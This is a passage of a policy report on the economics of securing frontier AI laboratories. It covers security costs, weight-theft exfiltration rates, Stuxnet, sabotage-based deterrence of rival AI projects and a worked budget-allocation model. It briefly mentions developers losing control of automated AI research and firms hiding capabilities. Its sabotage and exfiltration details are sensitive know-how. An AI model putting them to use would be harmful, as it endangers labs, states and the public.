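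Level 3 of the Defense Department's CMMC rule adds 24 requirements against more advanced attackers. The department estimated that the engineering would cost a small company $2.7 million initially and about $490,000 a year after that, and a larger company $21.1 million initially and about $4.1 million a year. CMMC was not written for AI training clusters, but these figures suggest that a large laboratory starting well below SL3 would spend at least tens of millions of dollars. They are of little use for estimating the cost of SL5, which needs new buildings and chips.

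The direct costs of security may be small relative to a data centre's budget. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year. Its model covers servers, buildings, energy, staff, land and taxes, but has no separate line for security. Hiring 500 more guards and vetting staff at $150,000 each a year would add $75 million, or less than 1 per cent.

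Lost computing time is more expensive. At $8.5 billion a year, a day costs about $23 million, most of which the operator pays whether or not the chips are working. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, notes that this complicates decisions about containing an attack. An operator that stops a cluster for a week to investigate a false alarm wastes about $160 million, so it may be tempted to keep the cluster running even when an intrusion is real. Ordinary monitoring tools may also be unable to handle the traffic inside a training cluster, which would make false alarms harder to rule out quickly.

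### The price of opening late

Security can also delay the opening of a data centre. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt site in the United States and estimated its total value at about $10 billion, which covers twelve years and an allowance for its value afterwards.

| Delay in opening | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million |
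| 6 months | $353 million |
| 1 year | $543 million |
| 18 months | $877 million |

Delaying the site by a year would cost more than doubling the price of electricity. At full capacity, the site would earn nearly $200 million in revenue each month, but the loss from a delay is only about a quarter of the revenue missed during it, because most of that revenue comes later and the operator can put off buying some of the equipment.

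For a laboratory in a race, however, even the full revenue may be too low an estimate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with an earlier start can train better models, which attract more customers and help produce the next generation of models. They also warn that much of the relevant data is proprietary and that the trends are more reliable than any single figure.

These estimates help in deciding whether to build for SL5 now. Suppose shielding and secure construction add $100 million to the price of a 100-megawatt site, and adding them later would close the site for six months at a cost of $353 million. Including them from the start would then be worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 was above 28 per cent. The real threshold is probably lower, because closing a working site leaves expensive chips idle and the later building work costs money too. But if the early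 work delayed the opening by three months, its cost would rise to $278 million and the threshold to 79 per cent.

### What secrecy does to research

Secrecy also places burdens on other researchers that don't appear in any project budget. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) studied US patent secrecy during the Second World War. The government put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the patent office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

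The secrecy orders lasted a few years and seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But companies that received them moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the inventions and further work based on them.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because wartime orders stopped inventors from patenting or selling their work, whereas a laboratory that keeps its methods secret can still sell the resulting model. Frontier companies also already keep many methods secret, so stricter rules would add less secrecy than the orders did. The evidence is more relevant to a government imposing secrecy on a whole field than to one company tightening its own rules.

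Suspicion can drive people away even if the rules are reasonable. The US Department of Justice's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, brought cases against some academics. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities shortly before and after the programme ended. They found that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.

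The survey measured fear and intentions, so it doesn't show how much research the country lost. Frightened scientists may also have been more likely to answer, and the initiative was only one of several sources of tension at the time. But the percentages are large enough to matter to an industry that depends on foreign-born researchers. If a tenth of those who had thought about leaving did leave, the group would lose 6 per cent of its members. A laboratory should vet people on their conduct and access, and count the departure of people who pass as a drawback of vetting.

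### Can a laboratory protect only its weights?

Some people in the field believe that strong security isn't worth having because it would slow AI research too much. Brundage, who calls them "security doomers", thinks their position is reasonable. Attackers have many ways in and need only one to work. He wrote in 2025 that no company leads its closest competitor by more than a few months, so a company that slows down alone may quickly fall behind. AI research also depends on conversation and wide access, and extreme security measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect.

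He disagrees with their conclusion because a laboratory doesn't have to protect everything equally. Weights are too large to memorise, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, even inside the company. Researchers can send a model questions and get answers while the weights stay in a guarded data centre. He compares weights to the private keys behind internet encryption, which companies keep in vaults even though billions of people depend on them.

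Limiting outbound data protects models in internal use better than it protects popular products. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second needs about four megabytes a second, and a thief with that much capacity could copy two terabytes in six days. The laboratory would therefore have to check what leaves as well as how much. Brundage suggests allowing only approved kinds of queries and responses, in fixed daily volumes, and investigating anything else. Unreleased models are both easier to lock up and more valuable to a thief, so they are the best candidates for narrow protection.

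Brundage also expects protection to become less expensive and to slow work less. Governments could pay for research that every laboratory would use, and companies could share tested designs for giving staff access to models without exposing the weights. A slowdown too large for one company to accept alone would do less damage if competitors followed the same rules and shared the cost of making them less burdensome. Foreign rivals would not be bound by those rules, so this approach would reduce the commercial disadvantage more than the strategic one. Brundage admits that nobody will know how far these burdens can be reduced until someone tries.

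Narrow protection leaves most know-how exposed. Brundage accepts this because he thinks guarding more than a small part of a laboratory's methods would be too costly, and because a thief still needs computing power to use them. The loss could still be serious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival a year behind in methods needs almost three times as many chips to get the same result.

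They identify 44 ways to steal know-how, and the experts they consulted thought that approaches through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence they propose is to divide information so that few people know a whole method. At the top two security levels, companies might also restrict researchers' travel and communication. These rules hinder productivity more than protecting weights does, because they affect everyone who works with the ideas, while an enclave mainly affects those who work with the files.

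A laboratory can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at SL4 and its know-how at SL2, where the measures are mostly good practice and place little burden on staff. It could then move a few exceptional methods into a small compartment for as long as they remain valuable. If a rival is likely to rediscover a method within eight months, keeping it secret for two years would slow a whole research team, and most of that slowdown would be wasted.

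## What offensive spending buys

Money not spent on protection can speed up progress or, if a government spends it, delay a rival. AI developers know roughly what more computing power will do for them, but estimates of the delay caused by even the best-documented act of sabotage range from almost nothing to several years.

### How money buys lead

The most direct way to buy a lead in AI is to train with more computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report two growth rates that give a rough estimate of how much more is needed. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 14 per cent a month. Better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, which is equivalent to another 9 per cent a month. Together, these rates imply monthly progress equivalent to a 25 per cent increase in computing power. A laboratory that trains with 25 per cent more computing power than an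 equally skilled rival is therefore about one month ahead.

The table applies this to a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion.

| Lead gained | Extra spending | Cost of the last month gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $250 million | $250 million |
| 2 months | $560 million | $310 million |
| 4 months | $1.4 billion | $490 million |
| 8 months | $5.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

Each month costs a quarter more than the one before, because the laboratory has to multiply its computing power rather than add a fixed amount. Later months would probably cost even more, because a laboratory that wants six times as many chips this year may find that nobody can make or power them in time. Its extra money will then mostly raise prices. Scarcity does help the leader in one way, since its rival can't use the chips the leader has bought.

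The laboratory also has to pay for its lead again with each new model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If that continues, the first month of lead in the table will cost $500 million next year and $1 billion the year after.

The calculation assumes that both laboratories have equally good methods and data. A new training method might gain several months for the salaries of a few engineers, but a laboratory can't buy one on demand. The table is therefore a guide to what spending on chips buys, and is of little use for judging spending on research staff.

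If China is seven or eight months behind, as IAPS estimates, the same arithmetic implies that the United States has five or six times as much effective computing power. Dividing American spending by eight months would give an average price per month of lead, which is much lower than the price of the next month. The gap also reflects China's shortage of chips and its copying of American models. If David Sacks is right that an open Chinese model has matched the American products on sale, the extra American spending has bought hardly any lead in released models.

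Returns might stop diminishing if AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automation makes progress ten times faster, so a decade of development takes a year. A laboratory that starts this process one month before its rival would make ten months of ordinary progress before the rival begins. It might also hide its progress. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds in a formal model that racing ahead becomes more attractive when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

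But Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a developer who ran such a process at full speed would very likely lose control of it. The leader's spending would then have helped create a danger to everyone, including itself. Some AI executives seem to take this kind of risk seriously. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of frontier AI, and the heads of several competitors supported him.

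### The share that leaks to a rival

A programme keeps only the part of its gain that its rival can't copy:

> Lead gained = months by which the owner speeds up × (1 − share of the gain that the rival copies)

If a laboratory spends $560 million to finish two months sooner and its rival copies half the gain, the lead grows by one month. Each month of added lead then costs $560 million, instead of the $280 million it would have cost if the rival had copied nothing.

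In an extreme case, the rival makes all its progress by copying released models and always needs eight months to do it. If the leader doubles its spending and releases every model earlier, it benefits from having better models sooner, but the rival is still eight months behind.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the share that leaks. Judging by the distillation campaigns and the performance of DeepSeek's R1, it is well above zero for released models but probably well below 100 per cent. A planner could try 20 and 60 per cent. The two months would cost $350 million per month of lead if 20 per cent leaks, and $700 million if 60 per cent does.

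Spending on chips buys a lead that is harder to steal than one based on ideas, because a rival can copy a training method but not a data centre. However, ideas are often the cheaper way to get ahead.

### What Stuxnet cost each side

Offensive spending can pay for theft, as it did for East Germany, but a leader usually has little to gain from stealing a follower's technology. A leader's offensive spending mostly pays for sabotage. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's centrifuges, is the best-documented case.

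*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) estimates what Stuxnet cost both sides and what each thought was at stake. According to the totals in Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. Both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so she doubts that either worried much about the cost.

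The attackers' main expense was skilled labour. According to Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security), the attackers had to learn how the Iranians ran their centrifuges, which engineers generally don't record on a computer. Collecting that knowledge took human spies as well as hackers.

Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who analysed Stuxnet's code, estimated that well over half of its development cost went on hiding the attack (quoted in Schneier, 2013, *More on Stuxnet*).

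Slayton describes her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, which she made partly to show how uncertain such estimates are. The billion dollars that Brundage mentions is not far outside her range. Her total for the attackers covers what they spent on Stuxnet, not what Iran's later retaliation cost other people. She also points out that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which add to the cost of getting in.

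Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. It was an enormous operation, and Natanz was an isolated plant with no outside network connection, which made it cheap to defend. Slayton replies that an atypical case can be worth studying because states want to imitate it. That justifies studying Stuxnet, but Valeriano's point still limits what we can infer from it. A frontier laboratory has thousands of staff and customers connected to its systems, so it can't defend itself as cheaply as Natanz could.

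Other evidence favours the attacker. Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, cite the analyst Martin Libicki, who argued in 2009 that it takes far more than a dollar of defence to offset another dollar of offence. Libicki was writing about the security of military networks in general, whereas Slayton studied an attempt to damage machinery in secret. Causing a precise physical effect is expensive, even though breaking in is often cheap. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), specialists still disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the overall advantage, although they appear to lean towards the attacker.

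### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

The Stuxnet worm damaged about 980 centrifuges, roughly a fifth of those at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Early estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program were three to five years, but later estimates were months, according to the Cato Institute, a US think tank.

Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years. The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks* reports that the Obama administration's internal estimates were 18 months to two years, but these seem to cover the whole sabotage campaign, not just Stuxnet. Slayton's policy brief gives a delay of less than three months.

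Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is the most sceptical. She finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and thinks the 2009 version of Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), her reasons are that the attack exposed weaknesses the Iranians would otherwise have missed and that they had more centrifuges afterwards than before.

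The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth is good evidence that Stuxnet didn't stop the programme, but weaker evidence that it caused no delay, because the stockpile might have grown faster without the attack.

Langner thinks the attackers behind Stuxnet chose to wear out Iran's centrifuges gradually rather than destroy the plant, so that Iranian engineers would lose confidence in their own work. He estimates that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet, because Iran could already mass-produce replacements. In the summer of 2010, according to Langner, it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage.

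The table shows the cost of a month of delay under different assumptions. The lower attack cost is an illustrative figure within Slayton's range, and the higher is Brundage's.

| Delay | If the attack cost $300 million | If the attack cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $100 million a month | $333 million a month |
| 18 months | $17 million a month | $56 million a month |
| 24 months | $13 million a month | $42 million a month |

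The table's highest estimate for the cost of a month's delay is about 25 times its lowest, mostly because the length of the delay is uncertain. Even at the highest estimate, the delay may have been worth the money. If the programme was worth $10 billion a year to each side, a month's delay was worth about $830 million. The attackers probably spent far more than the defenders, but this doesn't show that they wasted their money. They did waste it if Barzashka is right that Iran came out ahead.

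### What followed the attack

Iran built up its own cyber forces after Stuxnet. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) lists the main attacks that followed. In 2012 Iran destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. In 2012 and 2013 it disrupted services at several American banks. It then attacked the Sands casino company, whose owner had called for the United States to bomb Iran.

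It is hard to say how many of these attacks resulted from Stuxnet. Some analysts see the attacks on the banks as revenge for Stuxnet, while others see them as a response to economic sanctions. The Sands attack came within months of the owner's remarks. Most of the victims had no part in Stuxnet, so an agency that looked only at its own budget would not count their losses.

Some writers credit Stuxnet with bringing Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement, while Slayton thinks it probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium. Both are possible, but nobody can measure either effect with much confidence. Stuxnet did not settle the dispute. In 2021 another attack, which Aanonsen attributes to Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran, including Natanz again, with conventional weapons.

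### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

A government might buy the means of sabotage in the hope of never using them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States and China already deter each other in this way, or soon will. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that gets far ahead in AI threatens its rivals' survival. It could dominate them if it keeps control of its systems, and if it loses control everyone is in danger.
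2. Rivals can find out what the leading project is doing through espionage.
3. They can disable the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting its training runs, go on to attack cooling and power systems, and finally bomb the data centres.
4. The project can't protect itself against all of this at an acceptable cost.
5. Its owner knows this and so doesn't try for a monopoly. Each side is vulnerable, so the threat restrains both.

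For the fourth step, they consider burying data centres deep underground, because nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. They say construction could take three to five times as long as usual and bring a project's total cost, including the AI chips, to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

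Delay may be a bigger obstacle to burying a site than cost. If an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. A programme with an eight-month lead would lose it by waiting the extra four to eight years.

Besides burial, an owner could protect against a strike by keeping copies of its models elsewhere and spare computing capacity at other sites, much as Iran kept thousands of centrifuges in storage. This wouldn't stop an attack, but it would shorten the delay it could cause, which would make the threat of an attack a weaker deterrent.

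Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want strong security for model weights, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. A government that accepted both recommendations would protect its AI projects against theft but leave them open to sabotage by other great powers. In practice it is hard to protect against theft alone, because an air-gapped network that keeps thieves out also keeps saboteurs out.

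### Objections to the deterrence argument

Deterrence requires each side to know how far the other has got with AI. Laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them, and a rival will be less able to rely on spies to learn about those models as security improves. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage is now easy at most AI companies, where a single unknown flaw in employees' phones or messaging software would be enough. They also suggest that states could demand inspections in return for holding back from sabotage, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies, though they call the AI inspectors speculative.

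Attribution is a problem because a threat restrains only those who know about it. According to Aanonsen, managers at Natanz blamed human error for the damage. An attack like that delays the victim without deterring anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the unpredictability of training runs helps to hide covert attacks, but they also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. States can do both if they advertise the capability and hide each use of it. However, a government can't easily prove that it has a secret way into a rival's systems without helping the rival to close it.

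The threat may also not be credible. Valeriano made this objection to cyber deterrence in general, years before *Superintelligence Strategy*, because states had carried out so few serious attacks. Stuxnet adds to the doubt, since it took years to prepare and may have caused less than three months' delay. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, argues that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, and tend to be too slow, weak or unreliable to achieve much. Jason Healey, another specialist, answers that states haven't yet tried for higher stakes, and that attacks on many systems at once could do more. The threat to bomb a data centre doesn't have this weakness but carries a much greater risk of war.

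To limit that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on what counts as escalation, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they needn't use missiles. The record between Iran and its opponents gives their case some support. Aanonsen cites a count of more than fifty publicly known cyber operations by early 2022, and the attacks didn't become steadily more severe. But neither side in that conflict believed that a computer program was about to give the other lasting dominance, and a state that did believe this might bomb first.

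The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous rival sets the threshold. They want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but admit defining the thresholds is one of the hard problems. An ordinary training run and the first stage of a bid for dominance could look the same from outside, since both use the same chips.

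There is a fairly strong case that data centres are vulnerable to a determined state. It is less clear that rivals would recognise the moment to attack, agree on what justifies an attack, and keep the conflict from spreading. A planner could reasonably assume that the threat of attack has some value in slowing an open bid for dominance, but should not count on it to stop ordinary competition or theft.

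### What cyber budgets hide

It can be hard to tell from a government's cyber budget how much goes to attack and how much to defence, because a label like "cyber operations" can cover protecting one's own networks as well as breaking into other people's. The Pentagon's 2020 allocation for cyber operations, which RAND cites, has this limitation and is also too old to describe present spending.

Much of the spending serves both attack and defence. The two need similar skills, as International Security notes, and one of the best ways to test a system is to attack it. Huntley and Shives add that spying on an opponent's network can be a defensive act, much like using radar. An official may therefore have no good basis for classing a team's salaries as offensive or defensive spending.

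Secret budgets hide spending on attack, especially by intelligence agencies. Public accounts also understate spending on defence, because private companies own much of the infrastructure that needs protecting and pay for its security themselves. Even an accurate breakdown of government spending on attack and defence wouldn't show how many months of delay the money bought, or whether the next million would achieve more if spent on attack than on defence.

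### Why the returns on attack look better than they are

Some of the money an agency spends on sabotage buys tools that expire. According to Langner, the first version of Stuxnet would have become useless when Iran changed the number of centrifuges in its cascades. Bellovin notes in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that an attacker needs excellent intelligence to hit any well-defended target, and the agency has to keep that intelligence current. Using a tool can also reveal it, after which defenders everywhere start looking for it.

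An expired tool can still cause harm if others obtain it. An article in War on the Rocks discusses several cyber incidents that allegedly began with tools the NSA had developed. This risk varies greatly between tools. The part of Stuxnet that did the damage would work only on the equipment at Natanz, so nobody else could use it without major changes.

Secrecy about failures makes the average return look better, because people mostly hear about operations that worked. Slayton asked an organiser of an NSA training exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said they didn't collect the figure, because recording each attempt would distract the people carrying it out.

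An agency may also count a break-in to a rival's network as a success even if the rival loses no time. Suppose it mounts ten operations at $30 million each. Four get in, and one of those delays the rival by four months. The agency could report four successes, but it has spent $300 million for a single four-month delay.

| What the agency counts | Apparent result |
|---|---|
| Cost of each successful break-in | $75 million |
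| Cost of a month's delay, using only the operation that worked | $7.5 million |
| Cost of a month's delay, using all ten operations | $75 million |
| The same, after $200 million of damage from retaliation | $125 million |

The second row gives the price of a month as it would appear in a history of the one famous success, and the fourth gives the price the country actually paid. In this example, the price paid is almost seventeen times the price in the history.

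## Comparing the next dollar on protection and on offence

A programme gets the longest expected lead from a fixed budget when the next dollar would add the same expected lead whether it is spent on protection, capability or attack. Until then, the programme can gain by moving money. Suppose the next $10 million would add four days of lead if spent on protection and one day if spent on computing power. Moving $10 million from computing to protection then gains about three days. Each further move gains less, because the programme has already bought the best protections and is giving up increasingly useful computing.

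*The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* (McGuire, 1967) applied this reasoning to American nuclear forces. A defender facing both missiles and bombers should divide its money so that stopping one more unit of explosive costs the same against each. McGuire found no such formula for dividing money between attack and defence, because damage avoided at home and damage threatened abroad are different things, and governments value them differently. Owners in a technology race can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring most effects in months of lead, but they still have to convert other harms, such as a terrorist's use of a stolen model, into months before comparing them.

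The economist Harold Demsetz criticised McGuire for assuming that technology was shifting in favour of defence. Another paper at the same conference assumed the opposite, and neither gave evidence. A planner who assumes that attackers always win in cyberspace makes the same mistake.

The rule works best when the owner can move money in small amounts and returns fall steadily as spending rises. A laboratory can't buy half an isolated building, so for large purchases it should work out the total lead under each complete plan and choose the plan with the largest lead.

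Returns to protection may also rise before they fall. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that when attackers and defenders both spend more, the increase tends to help attackers at low levels of spending and defenders at high levels. Attackers need only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a system has a finite number of flaws, and a thorough search may find them all. A laboratory that sees little benefit from a small security budget could therefore still benefit from a large one.

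### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed an older rule in a February 1985 speech that discussed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), Nitze wanted any such defence to work, survive an attack and be cost-effective at the margin. The last condition meant that adding to the defence had to cost less than adding to the nuclear forces it was meant to stop.

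The Reagan administration adopted the test in a May 1985 directive. *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council* quotes the directive's aim of creating a "powerful incentive not to respond with additional offensive arms". If a defence failed the test, the Soviet Union could offset each improvement for less than the United States had paid for it.

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, worried that the test would defeat any plan to deploy SDI. His department estimated that a first deployment would cost $32 billion to $60 billion, and the fixed costs were hard to include in a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead. Tobey and Steiner thought his concern was legitimate. A laboratory has the same problem when it pays for a signing system or a secure building before it can protect a single model.

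People also disagreed widely about the cost of beating SDI. A Soviet source put it at 1 or 2 per cent of the cost of SDI, a claim that the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called extreme. People disagreed about the test's purpose too. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, quotes a campaigner for missile defence who thought Nitze's conditions were meant to kill SDI. A general who had worked with Nitze replied that they were meant to stop an early deployment that might not work.

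Nitze's test compares the defender's cost with the attacker's. Its main limitation for the owner of a technology is that the owner also needs to know what else its money could buy. A $50 million protection that a rival could defeat with a $20 million operation fails the test, but it may still be a good purchase if the rival has no team to spare and the technology is worth billions. A $1 million protection that takes $10 million to defeat passes, but it is a waste of money if it guards a method that rivals will rediscover next month. The test is most useful in a long contest where the rival can keep responding.

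### Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information:

> Net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

Here z is the extra spending on security. The chance that an attack succeeds is v before the spending and S after it. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

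In one of their examples, a successful attack would lose the firm $400,000 (L), and the first $100,000 spent on protection would halve the chance of success. If that chance starts at 50 per cent, the firm's expected loss without protection is $200,000. It should spend about $41,000, or 21 per cent of that expected loss, which lowers the expected loss to about $141,000.

The best level of spending depends on how quickly S falls as z rises. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas:

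> S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β
>
> S = v^(αz + 1)

The constants α and β set how productive the spending is, with α above zero and β at least one. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families, the firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss (1/e, where e is about 2.718). In many cases it should spend much less.

They also found that some information may be too vulnerable to be worth protecting. In an example using the second formula, again with L at $400,000, spending on security is worthwhile only if the attack's initial chance of success is between about 10 and 70 per cent. For some of a laboratory's know-how, the chance may be above that range, because so many people could leak it.

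The 37 per cent limit does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives formulas that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises the figure to almost 100 per cent. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm already had some security and faced no new fixed costs. They didn't intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses, so it excludes much of what a state would want to protect.

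They also assumed that spending on security doesn't change the threat. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, finds that the best level of defence spending rises when the attacker can respond by making the defences less effective.

Farrow (2016) points out in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that Gordon and Loeb considered information separately from the rest of a firm's activity, a further limitation that matters most for a laboratory in a race. The firm in their model compares spending a dollar on security with keeping it in the bank. If a laboratory could earn $2 by spending that dollar on computing power instead, it should stop buying protection once the next dollar of protection saves less than $2.

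### A worked case

An invented programme has $10 billion to spend. Its expected lead in months, E, is:

> E = 12 × √(K/10) × (1 − d) × (1 − 0.75p)

K is capability spending in billions of dollars. If the programme spent everything on capability, with no slowdown and no risk of theft, it would lead by twelve months. Because of the square root, it would need four times the money to double its lead. The slowdown, d, is the share of progress lost to security rules. The chance of a theft is p, and a theft would remove three-quarters of the lead.

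The programme can buy two packages of protection. Package A consists of secure boot, code signing and key management. It costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft from 40 to 32 per cent. Package B adds an isolated facility and staff vetting for another $1 billion. It lowers the chance to 12 per cent but slows work by 10 per cent.

The programme could also spend $1 billion of the same $10 billion on an attack with a 30 per cent chance of delaying its rival by two months. On average, the attack would add 0.6 months to the programme's lead.

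| Plan | Capability spending | Slowdown | Chance of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10.00 billion | None | 40% | 8.40 months |
| Package A | $9.95 billion | None | 32% | 9.10 months |
| Packages A and B | $8.95 billion | 10% | 12% | 9.30 months |
| Attack, no protection | $9.00 billion | None | 40% | 8.57 months |
| Attack and package A | $8.95 billion | None | 32% | 9.23 months |
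| Attack and both packages | $7.95 billion | 10% | 12% | 9.36 months |

Package A is easily the best purchase. It adds 0.70 months, whereas spending an extra $50 million on capability, with no protection, would add only 0.02. Adding package B to package A would gain another 0.20 months, or about six days.

Taking $1 billion from capability to fund the attack cancels 0.43 months of the unprotected programme's 0.6-month gain. The plan that includes everything has the longest lead, but only by about two days over packages A and B alone, before allowing for retaliation.

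### Protection makes capability spending more productive

Without protection, the programme loses on average 30 per cent of every gain to theft. Package A reduces that share to 24 per cent, and both packages together reduce it to 9 per cent. A programme already spending $10 billion on capability would gain 0.41 months from another $1 billion without protection, 0.45 months with package A, and 0.48 months with both packages, even after the slowdown.

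A larger programme gains more from the same protection because it has more to protect. If the budget were $40 billion and the packages cost the same, package A would add 1.4 months instead of 0.7, and package B almost 1.2 instead of 0.2. A programme that raises its capability budget should therefore reconsider protections it has rejected as too expensive.

Better protection also makes attack spending harder to justify, because the programme is more likely to keep any capability it could buy with the money instead. For the attack to lengthen the lead, its chance of success must be above 22 per cent without protection and above 27 per cent with both packages in place.

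### Slower work costs more than package B's price

Package B costs $1 billion, but the slowdown it causes harms the lead more than the expense does. The table shows the effects separately, starting from a programme that already has package A.

| Step | Change in lead | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Package A only | – | 9.10 months |
| Take $1 billion from capability | −0.47 months | 8.63 months |
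| Slow all work by 10% | −0.86 months | 7.77 months |
| Lower the chance of theft from 32% to 12% | +1.53 months | 9.30 months |

The slowdown does so much harm because the programme can't easily make up the lost progress by spending more. Under the square-root formula, working 10 per cent more slowly sets the programme back as much as cutting capability spending by 19 per cent, because 0.9 squared is 0.81. For a programme with $8.95 billion left for capability, that is like losing another $1.7 billion. Halving the slowdown would help slightly more than getting package B for free.

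This also affects how a planner would apply the 37 per cent limit. Without protection, the programme expects to lose 3.6 months to theft. Counting only their price, the two packages use up 0.65 months, or 18 per cent of that loss, which seems well within the limit. Counting the slowdown as well, they use up 1.8 months, or half the expected loss. Together they still produce a longer lead than package A alone or no protection. Gordon and Loeb's proof doesn't cover a single large purchase that slows all other work, so their limit is not a reason to reject package B.

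### Which inputs are guesses

Every number in the case is invented, but the earlier evidence gives some idea of which are reasonable.

The formula's estimate of the return on capability spending is plausible. It implies that adding $1 billion to $10 billion of spending would buy 0.59 months of lead, before accounting for theft. The earlier estimate, that a laboratory needs 25 per cent more computing power for each month of lead, gives about 0.43 months. Both figures assume that money buys progress as reliably in a large programme as in a small one.

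The 40 per cent chance of theft is harder to defend. It is above the range of 5 to 30 per cent a year suggested earlier, so it makes more sense as the chance over a programme lasting several years. Nobody has measured how much either package would lower the chance of theft.

Package A may do less against theft than the case assumes, because secure boot mainly prevents hidden sabotage. But the formula leaves out sabotage, so it may still undervalue package A.

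Little evidence supports the price given for package B, and a 10 per cent slowdown may be optimistic. In the earlier example of strict security, a twelve-month project took 15.1 months, a slowdown of about 20 per cent.

The next table shows how the results change when one assumption is different.

| Assumption | No protection | Package A | Packages A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 8.40 | 9.10 | 9.30 |
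| Package B slows work by 20% | 8.40 | 9.10 | 8.26 |
| Package B lowers the chance of theft only to 16% | 8.40 | 9.10 | 8.99 |
| Chances of theft are 30%, 24% and 9% | 9.30 | 9.82 | 9.53 |
| A theft removes half the lead | 9.60 | 10.05 | 9.60 |
| Package A alone lowers the chance of theft only to 39% | 8.40 | 8.47 | 9.30 |

Package A beats no protection in every row, so the programme can buy it without waiting for better estimates. The benefit of package B is much less certain. It improves on package A in only two of the six rows, and with a 20 per cent slowdown the programme would be better off with no protection than with package B. The programme should test the slowdown on one team before it spends the billion dollars.

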